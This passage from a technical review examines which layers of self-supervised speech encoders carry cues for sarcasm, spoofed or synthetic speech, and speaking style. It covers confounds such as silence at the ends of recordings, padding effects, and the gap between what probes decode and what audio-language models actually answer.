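Better evidence would require more recordings. Suppose two layers differ in accuracy by $\delta$ and disagree on whether they get a clip right in a share $d$ of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

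$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

test clips. For a difference of 3 points and disagreement on 20% of clips, that is about 1,700, more than the whole of MUStARD++.

### Removing the words or the delivery

CLASH is a more careful attempt to separate words from voice. Sun and colleagues made altered versions of all 690 clips in MUStARD and of 3,960 clips, 11.4% of them sarcastic, from CMMA, a corpus of Mandarin conversations. They trained or prompted each detector once and ran it on all the versions, so any change in its scores must come from the change in the sound.

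To keep the words but weaken the delivery, they set the pitch of each English clip to its median and evened out the loudness. In Mandarin, they only halved the pitch movements, because flattening them would have removed the tones that distinguish words. The clips in both languages kept their original timing and pauses.

They used a vocoder to keep the delivery but remove the words. A vocoder is software that splits speech into components and rebuilds it. They kept the pitch and the breathy or noisy quality of the voice, but replaced the changing spectrum, which distinguishes one speech sound from another, with a fixed one. A fourth version combined both treatments. In a fifth, a speech synthesiser read the transcript in a neutral voice.

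They compared three detectors. One was a linear classifier on eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 measurements of pitch, loudness, spectrum and voice quality. Another was a linear probe on the averaged last layer of WavLM-Large. The third was Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model from Alibaba, which they simply asked whether the speaker was sarcastic. These are the AUROCs without any surrounding dialogue:

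| Detector | Corpus | Original | Words kept | Delivery kept | Both weakened | Neutral synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | MUStARD | 0.554 | 0.543 | 0.522 | 0.456 | 0.499 |
| WavLM-Large | MUStARD | 0.612 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.442 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MUStARD | 0.775 | 0.669 | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.687 |
| eGeMAPS | CMMA | 0.466 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| WavLM-Large | CMMA | 0.584 | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.523 |
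| Qwen3-Omni | CMMA | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.695 |

The WavLM probe is weak on MUStARD, where its score of 0.612 is lower than the 0.660 from duration alone. It did equally well with the words kept and with the delivery kept, but this doesn't mean that it used the two equally. The version with the words kept also keeps the original speaker and timing, which may be what the probe relied on. On the neutral synthetic voice, its score falls between 0.46 and 0.54, the typical range for guessing with 345 sarcastic and 345 non-sarcastic clips.

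Sun and colleagues trained both classifiers only on Mandarin, so the classifiers had no chance to learn which English words signal sarcasm. The MUStARD scores therefore measure transfer to another language and another kind of programme. Vocal cues may not transfer either. Chen and colleagues found that sarcastic clips in MUStARD++ were louder at their peak and lower in pitch than non-sarcastic clips, while sarcasm in Mandarin stand-up comedy had longer pauses and more rises and falls in pitch. The WavLM result also covers only the last layer, so a probe trained on English at a middle layer might do much better.

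Qwen3-Omni relied mostly on the words. Replacing the actors' voices with a neutral synthetic voice lowered its score on MUStARD only from 0.775 to 0.687. Without intelligible words, it output "no" for every clip, and its AUROC fell well below 0.5, apparently because it rated longer clips as less sarcastic, while sarcastic clips are in fact longer.

Sun and colleagues therefore grouped the clips by length and weighted them so that sarcastic and non-sarcastic clips counted equally in each group. This reduced the advantage of words over delivery on MUStARD from 0.299 to 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.094 to 0.210). On CMMA, the advantage barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.148.

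Delivery still helped somewhat when the words were intelligible. On MUStARD, restoring the original delivery to intelligible clips raised Qwen3-Omni's AUROC by 0.106, and by 0.090 in comparisons between clips from the same speaker. Restoring it to unintelligible clips added just 0.027. This fits the idea that sarcasm lies in a mismatch between what someone says and how they say it. On CMMA, however, the gain for intelligible clips was 0.046, and it fell to 0.006 in comparisons between clips from the same conversation.

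### How much the voice adds

Audio also helped models detect English sarcasm in other recent experiments, but few of these can attribute the gain to delivery. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni without further training. On MUStARD++, macro-F1 was 53.9 with the transcript, 58.6 with the audio and 61.8 with both. On Chinese stand-up comedy, adding the audio to the transcript lowered the score from 58.4 to 54.8, and audio alone scored 56.3. The English test set has only 181 clips, which gives a margin of about ±7 points, and the researchers point out that the model can also get the words from the audio.

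The same problem affects ProSarc, a system that Singh and colleagues designed to detect changes in delivery within a sentence. They fine-tuned the top two layers of WavLM-Large, and the system reached an F1 of 75.3 on MUStARD++. A classifier using standard acoustic measurements scored 52.9, hardly better than the 50.0 from random guessing. The difference could come from finer details of delivery, or from the information about the words and the speaker that WavLM's vectors also contain.

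Chen and colleagues controlled for the words by always giving the model the transcript. They added either the full audio or a version without frequencies above 300 Hz, which keeps the melody and rhythm but makes the words almost impossible to recognise. Full audio improved F1 by 1.0 to 6.8 points over the transcript alone, and filtered audio scored only 1.0 to 3.7 points lower than full audio. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pitch, loudness and timing.

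However, part of that benefit came from labelling more clips as sarcastic overall. With full audio, the share of English clips in which Qwen3-Omni missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points, but the share of false alarms rose by 9.8 points. The false alarms tended to have high pitch and irregular pauses, although sarcastic speech in MUStARD++ is lower in pitch. Changing only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips that the models had classified correctly turned up to 60% of them into false alarms.

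## Synthetic and spoofed speech

Spoofing means passing off artificial or manipulated speech as a real person's voice, for example to get past a bank's voice check. The fake may come from a synthesiser reading a text, or from voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like someone else. An impostor can also replay a recording of the real speaker through a loudspeaker. A synthesiser can read any text, so the words are little help in spotting a fake and a detector has to rely on the sound.

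Synthesis can leave several kinds of trace. Real vocal folds vibrate slightly irregularly, and synthesisers often reproduce this badly. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) defines jitter, one measure of this irregularity, as the average difference in length between consecutive cycles of vibration, divided by the average cycle length. Shimmer is a similar measure for loudness, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the voice with the noisy part. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (Mallat, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes two other traces, abrupt jumps in the spectrum and, in converted voices, vowel resonances that move unnaturally. Replayed speech has a real voice but also carries the acoustics of the loudspeaker and the second microphone.

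Different detectors rely on different cues, even with the same encoder. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, one WavLM-based detector responded mainly to stretches without speech, another to particular speech sounds, and a third to the overall spectrum and word boundaries. So there is no strong reason to expect a single best layer.

Waheed and colleagues' spoofing scores depended on about 17 rare recordings. The studies below use thousands of recordings and report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector is as likely to reject a real recording as to accept a fake one.

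### Learned weights and shortened encoders

The broadest study concludes that the lower layers matter most. In *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025) froze small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They trained two kinds of classifier, a small neural network and the more complex AASIST, on a learned mixture of each encoder's layers. The ten test sets cover English, Chinese and Spanish, and include fake singing, faked background sound and partly fake recordings.

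The largest weights were on layers 1 to 6 in the 12-layer encoders and in the lower half of the 24-layer encoders, particularly around layers 4 to 7. PartialSpoof, a set of partly fake recordings, was an exception, with more weight on layers 12 to 21 of the 24-layer encoders. El Kheir and colleagues suggest that detectors of partial fakes rely on disfluent transitions between real and fake segments, which higher layers represent better.

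But a layer's weight doesn't measure how well a detector would do with that layer alone, or how much the detector depends on it. Won tested this dependence in a detector that uses attention to combine layers 6 to 18 of WavLM-Large. He removed one layer at a time from the attention step and measured how much the error rose. For replayed speech, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error more (a rank correlation of 0.62), but for synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28. Attention weights differ somewhat from the fixed weights that El Kheir and colleagues studied, and Won's detector also received an average of all 13 layers, which still included the removed layer. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using the weights to judge which layers matter most for detecting synthetic speech.

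In their second experiment, El Kheir and colleagues removed the upper layers and trained new classifiers on the remaining layers, so the results don't depend on interpreting weights. The table shows the error averaged over three encoders and both classifiers. The last column, calculated from their individual results, leaves out two Chinese test sets from the ADD 2023 challenge.

| Encoders | Layers kept | Error on all ten sets (%) | Error without ADD 2023 (%) |
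|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 22.7 | 12.7 |
| Small | 4 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| Small | 6 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Small | 12 (all) | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| Large | 4 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| Large | 10 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| Large | 12 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Large | 24 (all) | 18.0 | 8.3 |

The ADD 2023 sets distort the original averages because the error on those sets was between 45 and 74%, mostly worse than guessing. Without those sets, the small encoders still do slightly better with their first six layers than with all 12, while the large encoders do slightly better with all their layers than with half. The differences are small, so the conclusion that shortened encoders match full ones still holds.

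This means the upper layers add little once a detector has the lower ones, though they could still do well alone if they contain much of the same information. The experiment also can't show which of the remaining layers the detector relies on. Partial fakes are again an exception. On PartialSpoof, WavLM-Large with the simpler classifier had an error of 3.3% with 12 layers and 2.6% with all 24.

### Layer 4 or layer 11 of WavLM Base

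Two studies that tested single layers of the 12-layer WavLM Base reached very different results. Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, picked layer 4, while Mallat and colleagues found that layer 11 did best. The training corpus can't explain the disagreement because both teams trained on ASVspoof 5, a collection of crowdsourced recordings and fakes based on them. Their methods differ in other ways:

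| | Serrano and colleagues | Mallat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 4 | 11 |
| Test data | ASVspoof 5 and three other corpora | ASVspoof 5 only |
| Choice of best layer | By hand, from results across the test corpora | Lowest error on ASVspoof 5 |
| Pooling over frames | Mean | Mean and standard deviation |
| Data for choosing when to stop training | New speakers, same eight kinds of fake | Eight new kinds of fake |
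| Error on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set | 9.5% | 6.1% |

The most important difference is probably the test data. Serrano and colleagues wanted a layer that also worked on unfamiliar material, including social media fakes and synthetic speech in seven languages absent from the training data. On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, their layer-4 detector did worse than Mallat and colleagues' layer-11 detector. Layer 11 could therefore be best for ASVspoof 5 and layer 4 a better compromise across corpora.

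This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Serrano and colleagues report that the error rises again towards the top layers on every test set, including ASVspoof 5, whereas Mallat and colleagues found that it generally fell until layer 11. Pooling with the standard deviation, which measures how much each entry of the vector varies over time, might favour later layers. But Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tried both kinds of pooling on WavLM Base with an older corpus and found little difference. The conflict might also come from how the Serrano and Mallat teams decided when to stop training, but neither team tested this separately.

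Layer 4 was also a weak detector by itself, with an average error of 22.0% on Serrano and colleagues' four main test sets, compared with 15.2% for a classifier that combined all the layers and used more complex pooling. In the other speech encoders, the chosen layer ranged from layer 9 of 48 in MMS, a multilingual model, to layer 8 of 12 in wav2vec 2.0-Base.

The best layer also depends on the kind of fake. One system in Mallat and colleagues' development data joins snippets of real recordings. The error on its output was as high as 80% in the early layers but about 5% in the late ones. For three other synthesisers, the error exceeded 30% in the late layers and was lower in the middle. The average over all fakes therefore depends on which systems the corpus includes.

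Mallat and colleagues attribute the success of the late layers to voice quality. They found that correlations with jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio rose from 0.52–0.55 at layer 0 to 0.89–0.94 at layer 12, while correlations with most other acoustic measures peaked around layer 7. Elabid and Arar tested only one voice-quality measure, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, and found the opposite trend. Their linear probes predicted it best at layer 1 ($R^2$ = 0.91) and less well at layer 12 (0.72).

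The two methods measure different things. Mallat and colleagues found the weighted sum of a layer's features that best matched a set of 17 acoustic measures, then correlated each measure with that sum. A measure can be easy to predict from the whole layer but correlate only weakly with that sum. Their results therefore don't establish that voice quality is easier to read from the late layers, which weakens the explanation for layer 11.

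### Silence at the ends of recordings

A layer can also score well without detecting any trace of synthesis. In ASVspoof 2019, an older benchmark that many of these studies use for training, real recordings have more silence at the beginning and end than fake ones. Elabid and Arar measured a median of 0.77 seconds of leading silence in the real evaluation recordings and 0.05 seconds in the fakes. A simple classifier given only the silence lengths had an error of 18.8%.

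This cue can fail on fakes from other sources. The same classifier did no better than guessing on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet. The real recordings in that collection have a median of 0.00 seconds of leading silence, compared with 0.24 seconds for the fakes.

Mean pooling makes silence easy to read at any depth. If silence takes up a share $s$ of the frames, the average vector is

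$$\bar{h} = s\,m_{\text{silence}} + (1-s)\,m_{\text{speech}}$$

where the two $m$'s are the average vectors of the silent frames and the speech frames. A linear probe can estimate $s$ wherever these two averages differ consistently. This fits Elabid and Arar's finding that linear probes predicted the length of the leading silence about equally well from every layer they report, with an $R^2$ of 0.73 or 0.74.

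To find out how much detectors depend on silence, they trained a small neural network on each of WavLM Base's 12 transformer layers. They used the original audio for one version and trimmed audio for the other, and then tested both versions on both kinds of audio. The trimming removed the start and end of a recording wherever the sound was more than 40 decibels below its loudest part, but left pauses within the speech alone. Each result is an average over five training runs. These are the errors for layer 4 with mean and standard deviation pooling:

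| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 (%) | In-the-Wild (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.48 | 18.26 |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.75 | 17.63 |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.37 | 16.93 |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99 | 15.08 |

The first two rows use the same detector, so removing the silence alone raised its error on ASVspoof 2019 by 6.3 points. Across all layers and both kinds of pooling, the increase ranged from 6.3 points at layer 4 to 19.9 at layer 1. Detectors trained on trimmed audio depended on silence much less, and trimming their test audio raised the error by only 0.1 to 4.1 points.

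Training on trimmed audio doesn't restore the original accuracy. At layer 4, the error is 5.99% when both the training and test audio are trimmed, compared with 1.48% on the original audio. Much of the accuracy on this benchmark therefore came from the silence that trimming removes, although the trimmed fakes are still fairly easy to detect.

The effect also varied with the kind of fake. Trimming the silence from both training and test audio raised the error on A10, a synthesiser, by 17 to 24 points in the middle layers Elabid and Arar examined, but lowered it by about one point on A17, a voice conversion system. Voice conversion starts from a recording of a person, so its output may keep the natural silence at the ends, while some synthesisers produce almost none.

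On In-the-Wild, trimming silence throughout lowered layer 4's error by 3.2 points, but with only 54 speakers the estimate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 0.3). Xiao and Vu (2025), in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, found a much larger benefit for the 24-layer XLS-R. Their detector adds up the scores of separate classifiers on all the layers. Removing silence from the training data lowered its error on In-the-Wild from 16.83% to 6.90%, but raised its error on ASVspoof 2019 from 0.33% to 5.27%. A much lower error on the benchmark can therefore accompany a much higher error on recordings from elsewhere.

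### Comparing two rankings of layers

Trimming could raise every layer's error without changing which layers are best. To check this, Elabid and Arar compared the rankings before and after trimming with Kendall's $\tau$, which counts how many pairs of layers change places. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then for $n$ layers without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Four of their layers provide a small example, with errors on ASVspoof 2019 in percent:

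| Layer | Original audio | Trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.61 | 8.67 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 5.99 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 5.03 |
| 6 | 2.37 | 5.26 |

The ranking of layers, best to worst, changes from 5, 4, 3, 6 to 5, 6, 4, 3. Layer 6 moves above layers 4 and 3, and the other four pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 0.33$.

All 12 layers form 66 pairs, of which 14 swap order, so $\tau = (52-14)/66 = 0.58$. In 11 of the 14 swaps, layer 1 or layer 2 falls behind one of layers 7 to 12. Layer 1 drops from sixth place to last and layer 2 from fifth to tenth, while layers 7 to 12 keep their relative order. Silence was about equally easy to read from every layer, so layers 1 and 2 probably fell because they gave the detector less evidence other than silence.

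On In-the-Wild, $\tau$ was 0.73 or 0.76, depending on the pooling. The rankings may not be more stable there, because the confidence intervals are wide (roughly 0.4 to 0.8) and overlap those for ASVspoof 2019.

Trimming with the 40-decibel threshold didn't change the best layer, which was layer 5 on ASVspoof 2019 and layer 4 on In-the-Wild. Elabid and Arar then trimmed more strictly, removing sound at the ends that was more than 20 or 15 decibels below the loudest part. On ASVspoof 2019, $\tau$ fell to between 0.36 and 0.48, and the best layer moved from 5 to 6 with the 15-decibel threshold. With mean pooling, it also moved to 6 with the 20-decibel threshold. Layer 4 remained best on In-the-Wild.

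Neither trimming threshold removed exactly the silence. After trimming at 40 decibels, enough silence remained for a classifier to reach an error of 33 to 36% using silence alone. The 15-decibel threshold removed more than half of the typical real recording, probably including some quiet speech. The change from layer 5 to layer 6 is small, since the two layers were only 0.23 points apart after trimming at 40 decibels. The fall of the first two layers is much larger.

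### How padding changes the speech vectors

Recordings of different lengths can also affect the results through padding. Software often processes several recordings together and adds zeros to the shorter ones to make them equally long. In WavLM Base, this changes the vectors of the actual speech too. The encoder's first convolutional layer rescales each of its 512 channels using the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole recording:

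$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The padding counts towards both the mean and the variance. Suppose a channel has a mean of zero and half of the padded recording consists of zeros. The variance is then half what it would be without padding, so the normalized values for the real speech are about 41% larger ($\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$). The transformer layers receive these altered values.

Elabid and Arar measured the effect on 500 randomly chosen training recordings, padded to four seconds. At layer 4, the vectors differed from the unpadded ones by 31% of their average size. For trimmed recordings, which are shorter and need more padding, the difference was 44%. An attention mask, which makes the transformer layers ignore the padding, reduced these figures to 15% and 34%. The mask can't remove the effect entirely because the rescaling happens before the transformer layers.

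Trimming padded recordings would therefore change both the silence and the scale of the vectors. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each recording separately at its own length, up to four seconds. Padding did not consistently make detection better or worse. For layer 4 on In-the-Wild, it raised the error from 18.3% to 18.9% for the original audio and lowered it from 15.1% to 14.0% for trimmed audio, though the two cases used different pooling. They measured the effect only in WavLM Base, and encoders with another kind of normalisation may not have the problem.

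### What remains of the lower-layer claim

The advantage of lower layers is less clear when researchers choose layers by how well they work on unfamiliar recordings. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) ranked the layers of three 24-layer encoders before training a detector. They trained a probe on each layer with ASVspoof 2019 and averaged its accuracy over six test sets, five of them from other sources. The probes combined many small decision trees because linear probes did little better than chance on the other sources.

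| Encoder | Four best layers |
|---|---|
| WavLM-Large | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| XLS-R | 6, 7, 17, 19 |
| XLSR-53, an earlier multilingual wav2vec 2.0 | 14, 17, 20, 21 |

Only WavLM-Large has all its best layers in the lower half. In XLS-R, layer 19 ranked first, with 79.0% accuracy, and in XLSR-53 the four best layers are all in the upper half. A detector using the four best XLS-R layers had an average error of 4.6% on the five outside test sets, and one using the first six layers had 6.5%. Beheshti and colleagues present the six-layer detector as El Kheir and colleagues' strategy, which makes the comparison unfair, because El Kheir and colleagues recommended six layers only for small encoders and 10 to 12 for encoders of this size.

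Some changes to the choice of layers made little difference. Replacing layer 17 with layer 11 raised the average error by only 0.1 points, and a detector using just layers 6 and 19 did as well as the one with four. But a detector using layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 had an error of 25.3%, despite an error of only 0.4% on the ASVspoof 2019 development set. Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers on the same test sets they later used to evaluate the detector, which probably makes their selection look somewhat better than it is. However, layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four whichever test set they left out of the ranking.

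When a whole recording is fake, a detector can usually do without the upper half of the encoder and lose little accuracy. This is the best-supported part of the lower-layer claim, but the support doesn't extend to the first layers, because silence accounted for much of the rank of layers 1 and 2 of WavLM Base on ASVspoof 2019. The upper layers can still contain evidence of synthesis, as the results for XLSR-53 and for layer 11 of WavLM Base show. Elabid and Arar's trimming experiment covers only one small encoder, so it is still unclear how far silence affected the layer rankings of the others.

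## From the encoder into audio-language models

An audio-language model joins a speech encoder to a language model so a user can ask questions about a recording. The encoder turns the sound into frames. A small network called a projector then converts each frame into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. In Qwen2-Audio, for example, the projector turns each frame's 1,280 numbers into 4,096. The language model processes these vectors together with the text of the question and writes an answer.

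A probe can read a property directly from encoder layer 20, but the language model receives only the last encoder layer's output after it passes through the projector. Even if that input still encodes the property, the model's answer may not depend on it.

### The same sentences in seven styles

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed speaking style through this whole chain. They used seven styles from the Expresso corpus: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. Speakers in this corpus read the same sentences in different styles, so the words can't reveal the style. The researchers averaged each layer's vectors over the recording, then trained linear probes on three of the four speakers and tested them on the fourth, rotating the held-out speaker. Chance accuracy is 14.3%.

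In Whisper-large-v2's encoder, accuracy rises from about 50% at layer 0 to a peak of about 83%. The paper's text puts the peak at the last layer, 31, but its appendix gives 83.5% at layer 24 and 81.6% at layer 31. Accuracy also peaks late in the encoder, at 82 to 85%, in the other three models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni (which can also produce speech) and Chroma-4B (a spoken-dialogue model that can imitate voices).

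| Model | Encoder peak (layer) | Projector | Start of decoder | Middle | End | Correct spoken-tone answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% (20) | 78.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% (22) | 81.3% | 81.2% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma-4B | 85.3% (20) | – | 57.2% | 79.9% | 59.5% | 22.6% |

Probes read style equally well throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, but gradually less well through Qwen2.5-Omni's. In Chroma, accuracy drops sharply where the probed part of the decoder begins, recovers, and drops again. Probes with a hidden layer do no better at any of these points.

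For the last column, Koduru and colleagues asked each model to describe the speaker's tone and matched keywords in its reply to the styles. The probe scores higher on Qwen2-Audio's last layer than on Qwen2.5-Omni's, but Qwen2-Audio's answers are right far less often. Qwen2-Audio recognised 1.2% of whispered recordings, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9%. The ease of decoding a style inside the language model is therefore a poor predictor of whether the style will appear in the answer.

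Labels explain part of the gap between probes and answers, though. The probes were trained on Expresso's seven categories, while the prompt gave the models only a few example words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which is wrong by the scoring rule but a fair description of slow, quiet speech. The keyword list also has no entry for enunciated speech, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for those recordings. That would favour a model that often answers "neutral", and Qwen2-Audio did best on default and enunciated recordings.

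### When similar representations hide a difference

Koduru and colleagues also compared styles without a probe, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take a matrix $X$ with one row per recording in one style, and a matrix $Y$ whose rows are the same sentences by the same speakers in another style. After subtracting the mean of every column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

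where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. In Whisper it stays between 0.92 and 1.00 for every pair of styles at every layer, although the probes separate the styles well.

Both can be true because CKA is computed after subtracting the column means. Suppose whispering adds the same vector $v$ to every sentence, so each row of $Y$ is the matching row of $X$ plus $v$. Subtracting the means removes $v$, the two matrices become identical, and CKA is exactly 1. A linear probe can still tell whispered from normal speech by measuring how far each vector lies along $v$. CKA here measures whether the sentences keep the same relations to one another, which a constant shift doesn't change.

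Koduru and colleagues didn't probe the 36 layers of Chroma's first language model because CKA there was close to 1, which they took to mean that style had collapsed. Their own Whisper result shows that a CKA close to 1 doesn't establish this. They suggest that Whisper's later layers partly reconstruct the style from context, but the words are the same in every style, so they can't supply it. The information must have survived in a form that averaging over frames hides, or reached those layers by another route.

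At Qwen2-Audio's projector, by contrast, CKA falls from about 0.95 to 0.60 but the probe score hardly changes. The projector multiplies each input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$. A probe with weights $w$ on $x$ gives the same result as a probe with weights $u$ on the output $Wx$ if $W^\top u = w$, since then $u^\top W x = w^\top x$. Such a $u$ normally exists because the projector has more outputs than inputs.

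### How far the words determine the answer

To measure whether a model's answers followed the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues defined a leakage ratio:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}$$

Here $\hat t$ is the tone the model named, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when one variable gives no information about the other and 1 when each determines the other. A ratio near 1 means the answers follow the sentence much more than the style.

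The ratio is biased towards 1 because there are only seven styles but a great many sentences. In the extreme case where each sentence occurred once, knowing the sentence would always determine the answer, even if the model had answered at random. The researchers therefore recalculated it after sorting the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary:

| Model | Leakage, individual sentences | Leakage, seven groups | Sentences given one tone in all styles |
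|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.977 | 0.787 | 30.5% |
| Chroma-4B | 0.844 | 0.318 | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.272 | 0.020 | 0.6% |

Koduru and colleagues point out that both versions rank the models in the same order. But they classify Chroma as driven by content, while the second version puts it on the style side of 0.5. Grouping by vocabulary probably discards some of the emotional wording that the answers follow, so the second version may be biased towards style. The last column is easier to interpret. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" in all seven styles.

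The researchers attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its speech-generation training. That is plausible, but the two Qwen models also have different projectors and language models. The researchers also retrained only Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to decode and content harder, but the leakage ratio stayed at 0.98. They conclude that no linear projector can separate style from content, but their linear probes had already decoded style from the encoder. The failure would be explained equally well if the language model makes little use of the style information it receives.

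### Early layers for the voice, middle layers for intent

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Linear probes for age group, gender and emotion did best in layers 0 to 6. Their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and kept falling to near chance. Intent probes, by contrast, scored low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. The intent test used Fluent Speech Commands, where a list of the words in each recording is enough for a perfect score, so the researchers made it harder by training on 1% of the recordings and testing on phrases absent from that 1%.

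They checked the division between layers in several other ways. Recordings of opposite commands, such as turning a bathroom light on and off, became easier to tell apart by cosine similarity at layer 7 and stayed so until layer 14. In another test, one synthetic voice stated an age and then asked about activities that are risky for children. From layer 7, the vectors for "I'm six years old" and "I'm thirty years old" moved apart. When a child's voice and an adult's voice asked the same questions without stating an age, their vectors became more alike over the same layers.

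A logit lens then showed where the models prepare their output. This method applies a model's final word-prediction step to the vector at an earlier layer to see which word it would produce. The predictions began to match the final output closely after about layer 21.

Yang and colleagues concluded that training should connect layers 0 to 6 with layers 7 to 14. They fine-tuned different ranges of layers with LoRA on 9,000 synthetic recordings whose target responses suited the speaker. GPT-4.1 gave each new response 1 point if it suited the speaker's age, gender or emotion, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. These are the average scores:

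| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni: age, gender, emotion | Kimi-Audio: age, gender, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010, 0.100, 0.015 | −0.005, 0.085, 0.018 |
| 0–6 | 0.925, 0.950, 0.348 | 0.920, 0.875, 0.460 |
| 7–14 | 0.930, 0.925, 0.368 | 0.700, 0.710, 0.310 |
| 0–14 | 0.960, 0.945, 0.460 | 0.915, 0.970, 0.623 |
| 15–27 | 0.745, 0.745, 0.018 | 0.025, 0.020, 0.018 |
| 0–27 (all) | 0.915, 0.955, 0.393 | 0.890, 0.950, 0.623 |

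Training layers 0 to 14 worked about as well as training all 28, or better. Adding a classifier at layer 14 during training to predict the speaker's attributes raised the emotion scores to 0.503 and 0.625. With this addition, the share of suitable responses to children's risky questions rose from 7% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% in Kimi-Audio. The questions were new, but the 11 synthetic child voices seem to be the ones used in training. In a separate gender test with unfamiliar voices, Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 96.5% to 68.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell only to 92.0%.

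One row of the table casts doubt on the probe results. Training only layers 15 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni gave 0.745 for age and gender. The layers below were frozen, so their output must still have contained this information, although the probes on layers 15 to 27 came close to guessing. Averaging over the audio frames may have hidden the information, or the model may have moved it to the positions after the audio. Koduru and colleagues standardised the vectors before probing and could still read speaking style from Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer with 73.6% accuracy. A whisper is also easier to detect than most emotions, so the two results needn't conflict.

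### A language model with no speech encoder

Gemma-4-12B shows what happens when the language model has to do the encoder's work. It cuts the recording into slices of 40 ms and turns each slice into a vector with a single matrix multiplication. No slice has any context until the language model's own layers supply it. Rahul and colleagues found that its first dozen layers pass through much the same stages as a speech encoder:

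| Property (measure) | Best score (layer) | Layer 24 | Layer 48, the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch ($R^2$) | 0.93 (4) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Loudness ($R^2$) | 0.94 (5) | – | 0.03 |
| Speaker (accuracy) | 99.7% (6) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender (macro-F1) | 0.998 (8) | – | 0.998 |
| Dialect region (macro-F1) | 0.25 (10) | – | – |
| Phone (macro-F1) | 0.65 (11) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The final speaker score is almost exactly what a probe would get from gender alone. TIMIT's training set has 462 speakers, so guessing gives $1/462$, or 0.2%. If a probe identifies the gender and then guesses among the speakers of that gender, it is right with probability

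$$\frac{n_m}{462}\cdot\frac{1}{n_m} + \frac{n_f}{462}\cdot\frac{1}{n_f} = \frac{2}{462} \approx 0.4\%$$

where $n_m$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of men and women. By the last layer, a linear probe on the averaged vectors seems to find little else that distinguishes one voice from another.

Besides the shuffled labels and separate test speakers, the researchers used controls specific to this model. They supplied the audio without any written instruction, because self-attention could have carried the instruction's content into the audio vectors. A 40 ms slice often straddles two phones, so they scored phones only on slices at least 80% filled by one phone. Including the other slices made no difference. They also checked whether a probe for word beginnings was merely detecting a change of phone. The probe distinguished word beginnings from phone changes inside a word with a macro-F1 of 0.85, against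 a baseline of 0.43, though stress or the choice of phones could still have helped it.

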